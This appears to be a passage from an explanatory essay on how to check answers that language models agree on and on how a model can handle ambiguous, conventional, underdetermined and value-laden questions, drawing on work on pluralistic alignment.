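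When a question fails a test, the overseer should find out why. Answers about the famine vary with language, but a search for the mistake would turn up the censored documents. The question of eating meat fails nearly every test, yet a moral realist could still reply that, like Roman infant mortality, it has a right answer that present methods can't reach. The tests would help an overseer decide how much to rely on the models' agreement, but they wouldn't settle whether moral realism is true.

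### What to do with the result

If a question seems factual, the overseer should check the answer against a source other than the models. Agreement can help the overseer decide what to check first, but so can the harm a mistake could cause. If a wrong drug dose could kill someone, the overseer should check it even when the models agree, and probably before a pub quiz date they disagree on.

When a question is ambiguous, the model should normally ask what the person means. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* recommends asking for a location when rules on subjects such as tax or immigration depend on it. It also warns that frequent questions are a burden, especially for newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. If a model has to answer first, it can briefly outline how the rules differ between places, or state at the start which country it has assumed.

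For a conventional question, the model should name the convention. If asked how many continents there are, it can say "Seven, as schools in Australia teach, though many countries count differently", which is still short and won't mislead a pupil in Brazil. An open choice, such as naming a tree, needs no warning. The model can just pick one, or pick at random if the user wants variety. For an underdetermined question, it can give the answers that fit the evidence and say what observation, if any, would decide between them.

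On questions of value, a model can report the range of views. This is part of a broader aim called pluralistic alignment, which is to build AI systems that can serve people with different values and perspectives. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers in one response. A steerable model answers from a perspective the user chooses. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

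If asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain the main positions and what divides them. A steerable model could answer as a Jain or as a utilitarian on request. If 30% of a country's adults think eating meat is wrong, a distributional model of that country would say "yes" in about 30% of conversations. This would be useful for simulating a survey, but less useful to someone seeking advice, who sees only one answer and may take it for the model's considered view. Russo and colleagues' method of varying the values in a prompt moves models toward distributional behavior.

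Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, which is partly a value judgment. That decision also depends on classifying the question correctly. A model that treated the censored famine as a matter of perspective would present the government's denial as one view among several, when it should direct the reader to the burial records.
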